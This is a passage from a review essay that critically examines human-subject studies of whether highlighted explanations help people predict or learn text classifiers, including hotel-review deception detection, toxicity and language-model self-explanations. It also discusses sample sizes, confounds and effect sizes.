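Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME got the highest average rating on both kinds of data. The ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. A modest link is therefore possible, but these results don't justify using ratings in place of a test.

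### Answering the same questions twice

The experiment can't show that the explanations alone caused any improvement in the second round. Hase and Bansal attribute it entirely to them because the questions were identical, but by then students had also studied the 16 examples twice and had already thought about every test question once, which might raise their scores. They might also have been tired, or have repeated their first answers from memory, which would pull the measured change towards zero. Measuring these effects would require a group that went through all four stages without seeing an explanation, and the experiment had none.

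The researchers checked for regression to the mean, in which people who score unusually low on a first test tend to do better on the second, whatever happens in between. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the largest gains, because they did not come from groups with low starting scores.

Repetition affects all five methods alike, so it matters more for judging whether any of them helps than for comparing them. The near-zero average in the forward test could mean that neither repetition nor explanations had much effect, or that repetition added three points and explanations took three away.

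Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, used the same four stages with 36 people with a computer science background. The classifiers were detectors that decide whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. To give people a better chance of predicting correctly, the researchers chose test documents whose explanations resembled those of the ones they had studied. They compared LIME and Anchor with SHAP, which scores a word by its average effect across many combinations of the other words.

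| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.006 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.551 |

The researchers acknowledge that this design cannot separate the effect of explanations from that of growing familiarity with the texts. But repetition doesn't explain LIME's 9.7-point drop well, since the other two groups also repeated the questions and barely changed. The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats every answer as independent, while answers from the same person tend to be right or wrong together.

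A more likely cause is that LIME's highlights were bad. The researchers spliced together sentences by people and by ChatGPT, then checked whether the highest-scoring word came from a sentence whose source matched the detector's prediction. It did 54.6% of the time for LIME, 69.2% for SHAP and 56.5% for random scores. People who studied LIME's explanations may have learned something false from them. They still rated LIME the most useful of the three, including when asked whether it would help them in the next round of predictions.

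### Real highlights against random ones

To avoid repeated questions, Pruthi and colleagues divided 30 crowdworkers into three groups and gave each group different highlights. Each person saw 60 film reviews. The first 40 came with explanations of the model's predictions, and people guessed the model's output on the other 20 without explanations. One group saw highlights from LIME, one saw highlights from attention weights, and the control group saw random words highlighted.

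The random group guessed 75% of the outputs correctly, compared with 69% for the attention group and 68% for the LIME group. None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.14 for random against attention, 0.35 for random against LIME, and 0.87 for LIME against attention).

The model was normally 93.5% accurate, but Pruthi and colleagues, like Hase and Bansal, chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Someone who correctly judged every review would therefore match the model only 50% of the time. Scores of around 70% don't necessarily show learning, though, because Hase and Bansal's students reached a similar level in the forward test before they saw any explanations. Some reviews probably mislead people and models in the same way, for instance when a reviewer lists a film's faults at length and then recommends it.

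The comparison with random highlights also tests only whether real highlights help more than random ones, whereas measuring the learning effect defined earlier requires a group without highlights. Random highlights might distract people from the patterns that matter, which would make them a weak baseline, yet the real highlights still did no better. They might also do no harm, or make people read more carefully. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a fourth group that saw plain reviews.

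### What ten people per group can reveal

If a group gets a proportion p of n answers right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Ten people answering 20 questions each give n = 200. For a proportion of 0.7, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such groups is 3.2 × √2, or about 4.6 points. A difference must be about twice that, or 9 points, to be significant at the 0.05 level. A true effect of 9 points would reach significance only about half the time, and the true effect would have to be nearly 13 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

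This calculation understates the threshold because it treats 200 answers from ten people as if they came from 200 people. If people's underlying ability varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the threshold rises from 9 points to about 12.5.

The published p-values suggest that the real uncertainty was about this large. If they come from ordinary comparisons of two averages, the 7-point gap between LIME and random highlights had a standard error of about 7.5 points, and the gap would have needed to be about twice as large to be significant. The 95% interval runs from LIME being 22 points worse than random highlights to 8 points better. For attention, it runs from about 14 points worse to 2 points better.

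The experiment with curves by Baer and colleagues gives good reason to expect large differences between people on such tasks. Less accurate highlights reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than lowering everyone's accuracy a little. When some people work out the pattern and others don't, the average of a group of ten depends heavily on how many of them happen to be good at it. Even the experiment's groups of about 50 were too small to settle every comparison.

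Detecting a learning effect as modest as 4 points would take a much bigger study. With 20 questions per person and the same assumed spread in ability, each group would need about 200 people for an 80% chance of finding it. Even with unlimited questions per person, each group would need about 100.

Hase and Bansal had far fewer people in each condition. They collected at least three complete tests for each of the ten combinations of data and explanation, and assigned the remaining students to the composite method. Comparing each student with their own earlier score makes better use of a small sample, but most of the margins of error are still between 8 and 12 points.

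A finding of no effect in these studies therefore means that there was probably no gain larger than about 10 points. A gain or loss of 3 to 5 points remains possible. The hotel-review experiment gives only somewhat tighter limits. The results are evidence against the idea that a few dozen highlighted examples will make a text classifier predictable, because an effect that strong would probably have shown up even in small samples.

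Pruthi and colleagues suggest that people might learn so little because they see only a small, fixed set of examples and bring their own ideas about what makes a review positive. As a next step, they propose letting people test their guesses about the model on their own inputs. The editing task in the hotel-review experiment, which Pruthi co-authored, let people do this.

### Predicting language models

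Recent human studies have mostly tested language models' explanations of their own answers instead of highlights. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question, the answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and a related follow-up question, then predicted how the model would answer the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw the model's explanation. It stayed on screen while they guessed, so the study tests whether explanations help people while they can see them, rather than whether people learn from them.

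Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With about 700 guesses per phase, the margin of error on a 2-point gain is around 5 points even if all guesses are independent. Accuracy rose 6 points with follow-ups that added background facts, did not change with those written by the model Llama 3.3, and fell 2 points with those written by GPT-3.5. Hong and Roth therefore overstate the result for people when they write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for people as well as for language models acting as judges. The much larger rise in confidence is concerning because people felt far better able to predict the model than they were.

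The volunteers' written comments help explain the uneven results. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led volunteers to abandon a correct guess.

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, studied longer outputs, whose exact wording nobody could predict. They broke GPT-4 Turbo's explanations into small claims, such as that a summary should include the key event, and asked people to check whether the model's outputs on new inputs fitted them. On average, 81% to 89% of the claims held for news summaries, depending on how the researchers elicited the explanation, but only 51% to 59% held for medical advice. The checkers could see the explanation,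 and the study had no comparison without one, so the figures measure how reliably the model follows its own explanations, not how much a reader would learn from them.

Studies without human participants have found larger and clearer gains. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the answers of 18 other models. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, but they were again available at the time of prediction. When Poché and colleagues withheld explanations from their language-model predictors at test, the gains were small, and clearest for labels that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. No one appears to have run the corresponding experiment with people, who would study a language model's explanations and then predict its answers without them.

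## Do highlighted examples teach people the classifier's task?

Someone choosing a hotel wants to know which reviews are fake and has little use for predicting a classifier's output. A classifier may have found patterns that would help them, and highlighted examples could teach people some of these even if they remain poor at predicting what the classifier will do.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) separates the two kinds of learning. The task decision boundary divides inputs by their true labels, and the model decision boundary divides them by the labels the model gives. The model is wrong wherever these labels differ. A person can get closer to the first boundary without getting closer to the second. If someone judges 60% of reviews correctly and a classifier judges 86% correctly, the two agree on 74% of reviews when the person is wrong about every review the classifier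 gets wrong, but on only 46% when the person is right about all of those. A person's accuracy on the task is therefore a weak guide to how well they could simulate the classifier.

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) reports the main experiments on whether people can learn the classifier's task. It distinguishes two uses of models. In "emulating", people supply the labels, as when they name the objects in photographs, and the model is trained to match them. In "discovering", the labels come from events in the world, such as whether a reviewer really stayed at the hotel, and the model may pick up patterns that people don't know. People have little to learn about sentiment from a classifier, because they can already tell praise from complaint. At telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, however, untrained people in this study scored 55%, while the two classifiers scored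 86% and 91%, so people could in principle improve by about 30 points.

What people would learn from the highlighted examples is less clear. A footnote in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020) suggests that classifiers do well on fake reviews because the paid writers had never been to the hotel, while the genuine reviewers had. If so, the cues would reveal a lack of first-hand knowledge and might not help detect a guest who stayed at the hotel and lied about it.

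### Ten marked-up reviews or six written rules

By then, the collection of hotel reviews had grown to 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews. Lai and colleagues trained their classifiers on 80% of these and tested both models and people on the rest. Their main classifier, a linear support vector machine (SVM), was right 86.3% of the time. Like logistic regression, it gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up.

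In the example tutorials, people read ten reviews and guessed whether each was genuine or fake. After each guess, the screen showed the true label and the SVM's label, and highlighted the ten words with the largest weights. Red meant a word pointed towards fake, green meant it pointed towards genuine, and darker shades meant larger weights. In a fake review that began "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!", the red words were "ask", "back", "be", "chicago", "i", "my" and "will", and the green ones were "on", "that" and "very". People had to wait at least ten seconds before moving on.

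The SVM happened to classify all ten reviews in every tutorial correctly, so the examples could not teach anyone where the model goes wrong.

Another tutorial gave people six guidelines instead of examples and required them to spend at least 30 seconds on them. The researchers paraphrased the guidelines from earlier papers. According to these guidelines, fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation. They are also more emotional and contain more verbs, superlatives and phrases like "what a lovely day". Genuine reviews have more concrete detail, especially about space, with words such as "small" and "bathroom". The guidelines are a global explanation because the earlier papers found these patterns with models of the same kind.

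Lai and colleagues chose the ten examples in three ways. One was random. Another was SP-LIME, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME paper that tries to cover as many important words as possible. It first gives each word j an overall importance:

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

Here W_ij is the strength of the word's highlight in review i, or zero if the word is not among that review's top ten. SP-LIME then looks for the set S of ten reviews that maximises

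Σ_j 1{word j has a highlight in at least one review in S} × I_j

Each word counts only once, even if several of the ten reviews contain it, so the most valuable review to add is one with important words that the others lack.

The researchers devised the third method themselves, drawing on education research which finds that people remember material better if they meet it again after a gap. It maximises

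Σ_j 1{(last position of word j) − (first position of word j) ≥ 3} × I_j

where the positions are places in the sequence of ten reviews. If "chicago" has a highlight only in the first and second reviews, it adds nothing. If it has one in the first and the fourth, it adds its full importance. Ten reviews with ten highlights each could show 100 different words, but at most 50 words could meet the repetition rule, so spaced repetition gives up breadth for a second look.

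Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so SP-LIME adds one review at a time, always choosing the one that raises the coverage score most. This guarantees at least 63% of the highest possible score. The guarantee relies on diminishing returns, so it does not carry over to spaced repetition, where a word adds nothing to the score until a later appearance.

A fifth tutorial combined the two approaches. People saw the guidelines for 15 seconds, then ten examples chosen by spaced repetition, then the guidelines for another 15 seconds.

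### Unaided accuracy rose by a few points

Lai and colleagues ran three experiments on Mechanical Turk, each with 480 people in six groups of 80, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. In the first, five groups each took one of the tutorials and a control group had no training. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help. Lai's doctoral thesis, *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (2022), gives the exact scores.

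| Tutorial | Accuracy without help | People who called it useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – |
| Guidelines | 60.4% | 80.0% |
| Random examples | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| SP-LIME examples | 57.8% | 72.5% |
| Spaced-repetition examples | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| Guidelines and spaced-repetition examples | 59.2% | 90.0% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the guidelines (p = 0.018) and the random examples (p = 0.007) clearly beat no training. The reported effect implies a standard error of about 1.8 points on the difference between any two groups, so this experiment is considerably more precise than the prediction studies in the previous section. Together, the five tutorials beat no training by 4.6 points (95% interval roughly 2 to 7), or about one extra correct answer in 20. This closes about a seventh of the gap between untrained people and the SVM.

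Contrary to what Lai and colleagues expected, examples did not beat guidelines, chosen examples did not beat random ones, and the combined tutorial did not do best. The random examples came out about three points ahead, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How the examples are chosen may matter little when people can absorb only a fraction of what any ten reviews contain.

People thought more highly of the tutorials than their accuracy scores justified. When asked whether the tutorial was useful, nearly three-quarters of those who took one said yes. People shown random examples were the most accurate but rated their tutorial lowest, while those given the combined tutorial rated it highest and had middling accuracy. Hase and Bansal also found that ratings were a poor guide to performance. Lai and colleagues still used the ratings to choose the combined tutorial for their second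 experiment, reasoning that accuracy had not distinguished the five tutorials.

### Signed highlights at test helped more

In the second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial, and the groups differed in the help they had at test.

| Help at test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| Unsigned highlights | 57.8% |
| Signed highlights | 70.7% |
| Signed highlights and the SVM's label | 72.3% |
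| The above and the guidelines | 70.5% |
| The above and a statement that the SVM is about 86% accurate | 74.0% |

Signed highlights raised accuracy by 10.3 points. Adding the label, the guidelines or the accuracy statement made no significant further difference. Anyone who accepted all the SVM's labels would have scored about 86%, so people who saw the labels must often have overruled them, usually wrongly.

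The unsigned highlights marked the same ten words in shades of blue, without showing which label each favoured. They did not clearly help or harm (p = 0.67). Participants had just seen such words in red and green and read rules about them, but apparently they remembered which label was favoured for too few words to benefit from the blue marks. Signed highlights don't require this memory, because a reader can count the red and green words and follow the majority.

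With signed highlights, 26 of 320 people (8.1%) did better than the SVM on the 20 reviews they were given, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. Lai and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that people and models together could do better than models alone. But with only 20 reviews each, some people will beat a model by luck. The average in every group was at least 12 points below the SVM's overall accuracy.

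### Training added to the help from highlights

The third experiment showed everyone highlights during the test. Half of the groups first took a tutorial with spaced-repetition examples, and half had no training. The highlights came from the SVM's weights, LIME applied to BERT, or BERT's attention weights.

| Highlights | No training | Training | Gain | Called the tutorial useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
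| SVM weights (signed) | 64.1% | 72.8% | 8.7 | 85.0% |
| BERT, LIME (signed) | 59.2% | 64.9% | 5.7 | 57.5% |
| BERT, attention (unsigned) | 54.1% | 58.2% | 4.1 | 47.5% |

Training added 6.2 points on average across the three kinds of highlight, a highly significant effect. Some of this gain may have come from learning to use the colours. A tutorial in which the colours are always a good guide to the truth gives people a reason to trust them, even if they remember none of the individual words.

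The SVM's highlights helped people more than those from BERT, although BERT was the better classifier, with 90.9% accuracy. Lai and colleagues conclude that simple models are better for teaching people. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the SVM's highlights were also exact, while LIME only estimates what BERT is doing. Applying LIME to the SVM as well would have shown how much of the difference came from the estimation. The attention highlights had another disadvantage in being unsigned, and untrained people who saw them scored about the same as people in the first experiment who saw no highlights.

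Simplicity could still be part of the reason. In Arora and colleagues' editing experiment, highlights from the linear imitation model also gave larger estimated gains than those from LIME or integrated gradients applied to BERT.

### The group that practised without highlights is missing

The next table puts the results for the SVM into the on/off scheme, with an extra row for people who had no training.

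| Training | No highlights at test | Signed highlights at test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% (experiment 1) | 64.1% (experiment 3) |
| Labeled examples without highlights | not tested | not tested |
| Spaced-repetition examples with highlights | 57.9% (experiment 1) | 72.8% (experiment 3) |
| The same examples and the guidelines | 59.2% (experiment 1), 60.4% (experiment 2) | 70.7% (experiment 2) |

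Only comparisons within an experiment are randomised. Participants were recruited separately for each experiment, so some differences between experiments could reflect who signed up. Reassuringly, the one condition that ran twice gave similar results, 59.2% and 60.4%. The results don't firmly establish that training helps more when highlights are available at test. The gain was 8.7 points with highlights and 3.3 without, but those gains come from different experiments, and the difference between them has a margin of error of about 5 points.

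Measuring what the highlights taught people requires a group that saw the same examples without highlights, but Lai and colleagues' control group skipped the training altogether. People who took an example tutorial also practised on ten reviews and were told the right answer each time, which might have helped them even without highlights.

Feedback alone can help on a similar task. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by the language model GPT-4o, and asked which was which. People who were told the right answer after each pair were correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who got no feedback until the end. The group given immediate feedback received no highlights or advice about what to look for. Their 9.7-point gain is larger than the gain from any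 tutorial in the first hotel-review experiment. The tasks differ, and comparing two passages may be easier to learn than judging one alone, but the result makes it plausible that feedback explains all of the gain from examples.

Practice with feedback can't explain the gain from the guidelines, because that group had neither. People who read six rules did as well as people who worked through ten marked-up reviews, and they took less time. Like the cue-word list, the rules are a global explanation.

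A group that practised on examples without highlights might even have done better than the highlight groups. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who lost AI help with arithmetic and reading comprehension did worse than people who never had it. The same harm is less likely here because highlights give less help than answers, and the tutorials showed them only after people had guessed.

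### A follow-up found no gain from the tutorial alone

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, repeated much of this design with a test before the training. They recruited 100 people, 25 for each of four kinds of explanation. Everyone judged ten hotel reviews, took a tutorial with ten explained examples, judged the same ten reviews again without help, and then a third time with explanations on screen. One group saw highlights from an SVM. The other three saw explanations from a logistic regression model that uses short patterns of words, such as a pronoun followed closely by another pronoun.

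The SVM group averaged 5.68 correct answers out of ten before the tutorial, 5.12 after it and 6.56 with the highlights on screen. Across all four groups, the averages were about 5.5, 5.5 and 6.6. The tutorial alone had no measurable effect, but explanations on screen raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points, similar to the gain from signed highlights in Lai and colleagues' second experiment.

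This is weaker evidence against learning than it looks. The screen showed people their earlier answers when they judged the reviews again, which may have encouraged them to keep those answers. With 100 people, the change from the first test to the second also has a margin of error of up to 4 points. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni chose their examples with the coverage method from SP-LIME, which gave a gain of only 3.2 points in Lai and colleagues' much larger experiment. Both results are consistent with a small effect or none.

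Some participants did pick up real regularities. One wrote that a review was more likely to be true if it said "location" instead of naming the city. Another, who scored eight out of ten with the SVM's highlights on screen, gave the rule "If it has more red than green" for spotting fakes, which can't be applied without the colours.

### "Chicago is deceptive"

Before their large experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering graduate students take a tutorial and then judge 20 reviews, explaining each answer aloud. Eight students saw only highlighted examples, four saw only the guidelines, and four saw both.

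Seven of the 12 who saw examples relied on memorised words or simple matching. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive", and complained that they couldn't "find a rhyme or reason" for the words. All 12 were confused about why the words mattered, and they made up reasons to help them remember. Some students formed their own theories about the reviews. One theory, that a fake review has nothing specific to offer, was close to the guidelines. Another was that nobody would bother to write more than five lines.

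All eight students who saw the guidelines remembered a couple of rules and used them, but the four who had only the guidelines said there were too many to remember and wanted to see them during the test. We can't tell how common these habits are from sixteen students in one department, most of them in computer science, but their experience suggests why the gains were small. Each word is another arbitrary fact to memorise, and a new review may contain few of the words a person remembers.

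Lai and colleagues offer a plausible reason for "Chicago", which is that people who are imagining a stay tend to name the city, while people who were there mention specific places. Someone who knows this reason has learned something about the task, whereas memorising the word only teaches them a fact about one classifier. The difference matters when the reviews come from another city.

Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, fitted a logistic regression model to the Chicago reviews and applied it to reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, where it was right 74% of the time. In those cities, the local city name is a strong sign of a fake, but the model had learned only "Chicago". The researchers then asked language models to suggest the broader patterns behind the predictive words, for example that fake reviews use prominent place and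 brand names. Adding scores for nine such patterns to the word-based model raised its accuracy to 78%, while a model using only the patterns reached 72%.

Explaining why certain words are predictive may also help people. In an experiment with 220 people, Qu and colleagues report that those who had seen the suggested patterns were significantly better at spotting fakes without help than those who had seen only the predictive words. The patterns are a language model's guesses about why the words are predictive, and they may not match anything the classifier computes. A reader could therefore get better at the task while learning little that is true about the classifier.

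## Do people learn from highlights that stay on screen?

In the hotel-review experiments, signed highlights that stayed visible during the test helped people most, as in Lai and colleagues' second experiment. Many other studies of highlighted text measure only how much highlights help while people can see them. They compare people who have highlights with people who don't, and never take the highlights away.

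Highlights may produce a gain of this kind by helping people as they answer, without teaching them anything. Suppose people who have signed highlights throughout judge 80% of reviews correctly, compared with 55% for people without them. If they are only counting colours, their accuracy will drop back to 55% when the colours disappear, but if they have also learned which words matter, it might drop only to 70%. Improvement over the session doesn't show that they have learned this, since they may only be getting better at reading the colours.

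### People mostly followed the label

The hotel-review study *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* compared eight kinds of help with no help. Each of the nine groups had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews after three practice reviews with the answers. The classifier, a linear SVM, classified about 87% of the test reviews correctly.

Two groups saw the ten words with the largest weights highlighted, but not the classifier's label. The highlights were unsigned so that their colours would not reveal the label. People with no help scored 51.1%, and both highlight groups did slightly but significantly better. Lai and Tan suspect that even this small gain depended on the practice reviews, which had the same highlights. One participant noticed that the practice review with the most highlighted uses of "my" and "I" was fake, and looked for the same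 pattern afterwards. This person learned something from a highlighted example, but each "my" was also highlighted at test, so the result doesn't show whether the participant would have spotted the word unaided.

Accuracy rose much more when people saw the classifier's label. It was 61.9% with the label alone, 72.5% with the label and highlights in shades of blue, and 74.6% with the label and a statement that the classifier was about 87% accurate. The highlights seem to have worked mainly by persuading people to accept the label, which they did for 78.7% of reviews. Someone who accepted it that often at random, with no idea when it was right, would score

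0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

or 71.2%. (The second term covers reviews where the person rejects the label and the classifier is wrong.) The real score was only 1.3 points higher. Highlighting random words also made people accept the label significantly more often than the label alone did, in 73.4% of cases. The real highlights were more persuasive than the random ones, so their content had some influence, but persuasion is enough to explain nearly all of the accuracy. Lai and Tan did not test anyone after removing the highlights.

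### A classifier that was usually wrong

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) showed 480 people 48 comments each from Wikipedia discussion pages. They asked them to predict what percentage of an earlier group had called each comment toxic, by choosing one of four ranges, such as 25% to 50%. The researchers deliberately included many comments that the classifier got wrong, so that people could not improve just by agreeing with it. The classifier chose the right range for only 37.5% of the comments, while people working alone did so for 54.4%.

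Four groups of 80 formed a two-by-two design, with the classifier's prediction on or off and red highlights on or off.

| On screen | Accuracy | Agreement with classifier | Toxic comments missed | False alarms | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
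| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant, although the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points. Two further groups saw the prediction with different styles of highlight. Accuracy was 52.6% in the group whose highlights marked only the most toxic passage, and 51.8% in the group whose highlights marked single words with large weights in a logistic regression model.

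The highlights did change the kind of mistake people made. On their own, they significantly raised the share of toxic comments people missed and lowered the share of false alarms. The classifier highlighted only text it treated as toxic, and usually highlighted nothing in comments it gave a low score. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted text and overlooked toxic passages outside it. The study did not test whether people keep overlooking such passages once the highlights are gone, because each group kept the same display for all 48 comments.

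The clearest benefit was speed. Seeing a prediction slowed people down by almost two seconds per comment, and adding highlights cancelled the delay.

### Faster, but no more accurate

*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) found larger time savings. Workers answered simple questions about texts, such as whether a scientific abstract described a study of older adults or whether an Amazon review was about a book. In the first two experiments, the highlights were passages that other workers had marked to justify their own answers, and the researchers had graded them for usefulness. None of the highlights came from a classifier's reasoning, so the experiments show how highlights affect readers, whatever their source.

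In the first experiment, with 1,337 workers, useful marks on every text did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three questions. Poor marks could lower accuracy. On the Amazon reviews, workers who had useful marks on only a third of the texts were significantly less accurate than every other group. In the second experiment, 255 workers read long abstracts, most of them with useful marks. The marks cut the median time per decision from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds in one version of the task and from 31.5 to 20.7 seconds in another, but median accuracy stayed at 67%. A third experiment, with 1,035 workers, used passages selected by summarising and question-answering programs, and accuracy again did not improve.

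In the first experiment, workers in the highlighted groups became less likely to make mistakes as they progressed, which looks like learning. The group without highlights showed no significant trend in accuracy, but that doesn't establish that the trends differ between the groups. Workers could also quit whenever they liked, so the later answers came from people who had chosen to stay.

Even if the improvement was real, workers may have learned to use the marks rather than to judge the texts. The decision times suggest that they adapted to the marks. Workers whose marks were all useless decided faster than workers whose marks were useful a third of the time, and Ramírez and colleagues think the first group had learned to ignore the marks. A final page without marks could have distinguished the two kinds of learning, but none of the three experiments had one.

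### Highlights that support a wrong answer

Highlights can also make a wrong answer look well supported. In Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, a version of BERT answered questions about short passages. When asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death, it answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The right answer, "Khagan", was in the same passage. The highlights fell on words such as "posthumously declared", which appear next to the wrong answer and match the wording of the question.

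The researchers divided 136 people into seven groups of about 19. Everyone judged whether the AI's answers were correct, and half were wrong. Two groups without explanations did better than the groups that saw highlights drawn by people, explanations written by ChatGPT, or highlights from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that traces the output back through the network one layer at a time. The group that saw highlights from integrated gradients did best, yet those highlights got the lowest ratings for helpfulness.

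None of the differences in performance between groups was significant, so the ranking may be due to chance. Performance was more strongly linked to trust. People who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with its explanations tended to do better. This is partly due to the study's design, because doubting the AI helps when half of its answers are wrong. Pafla and colleagues measured performance only while the explanations were available, so their study can't show whether the less trusting participants had learned anything about how the AI goes wrong.

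### An explanation taught people when it didn't come with the answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, did test people after taking the help away. People saw two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up three times with different meals, first in a pre-test, then with some form of help, and finally in a test without help. The AI was simulated and always right.

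The researchers measured improvement as a share of the available room. If c is the improvement, and pre and post are the shares of correct answers before and afterwards, then

c = (post − pre)/(1 − pre)

for someone who improved. Going from 60% to 75% correct gives 0.15/0.40, or 0.375. (For someone who got worse, the formula divides the loss by the starting score instead.) Each person also answered questions on other facts without AI help. For some of these facts, they learned only whether their answer was right. For the rest, they also saw the explanation after answering.

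| What the AI showed | Gain with the help | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards, told only right or wrong | Gain afterwards, told right or wrong and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| The same, after the person's first answer | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

Each row is a separate experiment with 221 to 268 people. All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers at the time, but they learned no more from a recommendation with an explanation than from feedback alone. Asking people to answer first made no difference, which surprised the researchers. When the AI gave only the explanation, people had to work out for themselves which meal it favoured, and they learned as much as people who had the right answer explained to them. A repeat with new participants gave the same pattern.

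Gajos and Mamykina attribute the difference to people thinking more deeply about the explanation. They acknowledge that the screen design may instead have drawn more attention to the explanation, because green arrows pointed to it in the third experiment but to the recommended answer in the other two. They tested people within a single short session, so the gains may not have lasted.

The result is discouraging for signed colours shown before a person answers. They work much like a recommendation, since a reader can add them up without thinking about the words. Unsigned highlights hide the answer but, unlike the sentence about avocados, don't give the reader a usable fact.

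The timing of the highlights is a less likely reason for the weak learning in the hotel-review studies. In the tutorials and in the editing experiment's guessing task, people answered first, then saw the right answer and the highlights together. This closely resembles telling people whether they were right and why, which taught them well in all three nutrition experiments. The nutrition feedback probably worked better because one fact about avocados is enough to answer the next question about avocados, while a highlighted "my" reflects only one of the many weights that decide how the next review is classified.

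### Wrong explanations left people worse off

If people can learn from explanations, they can learn something false from incorrect ones. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 people who classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person first classified six photographs without help, then 12 more in one of four conditions: no help, the AI's label, the label with a correct explanation, or the label with an incorrect explanation. They then classified a final six without help.

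GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the researchers checked them. The labels were always right. Incorrect explanations mentioned things visible in the photograph but described the features of a different style from the one in the label. People could therefore get every answer right by following the AI's labels, even when its explanations were wrong.

People who had read incorrect explanations were significantly worse at classifying buildings once the AI was gone. They also gave poorer descriptions of the three styles at the end. The size of the effect on classification is hard to estimate precisely because each person classified only six final photographs and each group had only 40 people.

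This result goes further than earlier work on wrong explanations. Baer and colleagues point out that those studies measured how well people did the task, so the harm could have come from changes in trust or reliance instead of understanding. Reliance on the AI can't explain mistakes people make after it is removed. But the final test measured people's knowledge of architecture, so it is evidence about whether they learned the classifier's task, not whether they could predict its output.

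The explanations were sentences, which a reader could remember as false facts. Highlights make no explicit claims, but they could plausibly cause similar harm, since a reader who repeatedly sees an irrelevant word marked in red may come to treat it as a warning sign. Accuracy dropped among people who studied LIME's highlights for ChatGPT detectors, which fits this account. An experimenter could test it directly by giving people correct labels with misplaced highlights, then removing both.

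### Two tests of losing an AI assistant

Two experiments from 2026 suggest different answers about what people retain after they lose help. Both gave people a chat assistant that could do the whole task for them, and neither used highlights, so they are only indirect evidence about highlighting.

The second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* gave fraction problems to a final sample of 585 people. They worked on three easy problems alone, then 11 more with or without an assistant based on GPT-5, which had the solution to each problem and would give it on request. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three final problems alone. People who had used the assistant solved 71% of these, compared with 77% in the control group. The control group also lost a side panel before the final problems, so a sudden change in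 the screen doesn't explain the gap.

The loss depended on how people had used the assistant. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose what to ask for, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with. The groups scored similarly on the first three problems, but those problems were too easy to rule this out.

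A randomised experiment in school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, described in *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), provides better evidence that the type of help matters. Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than students who practised without one. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this.

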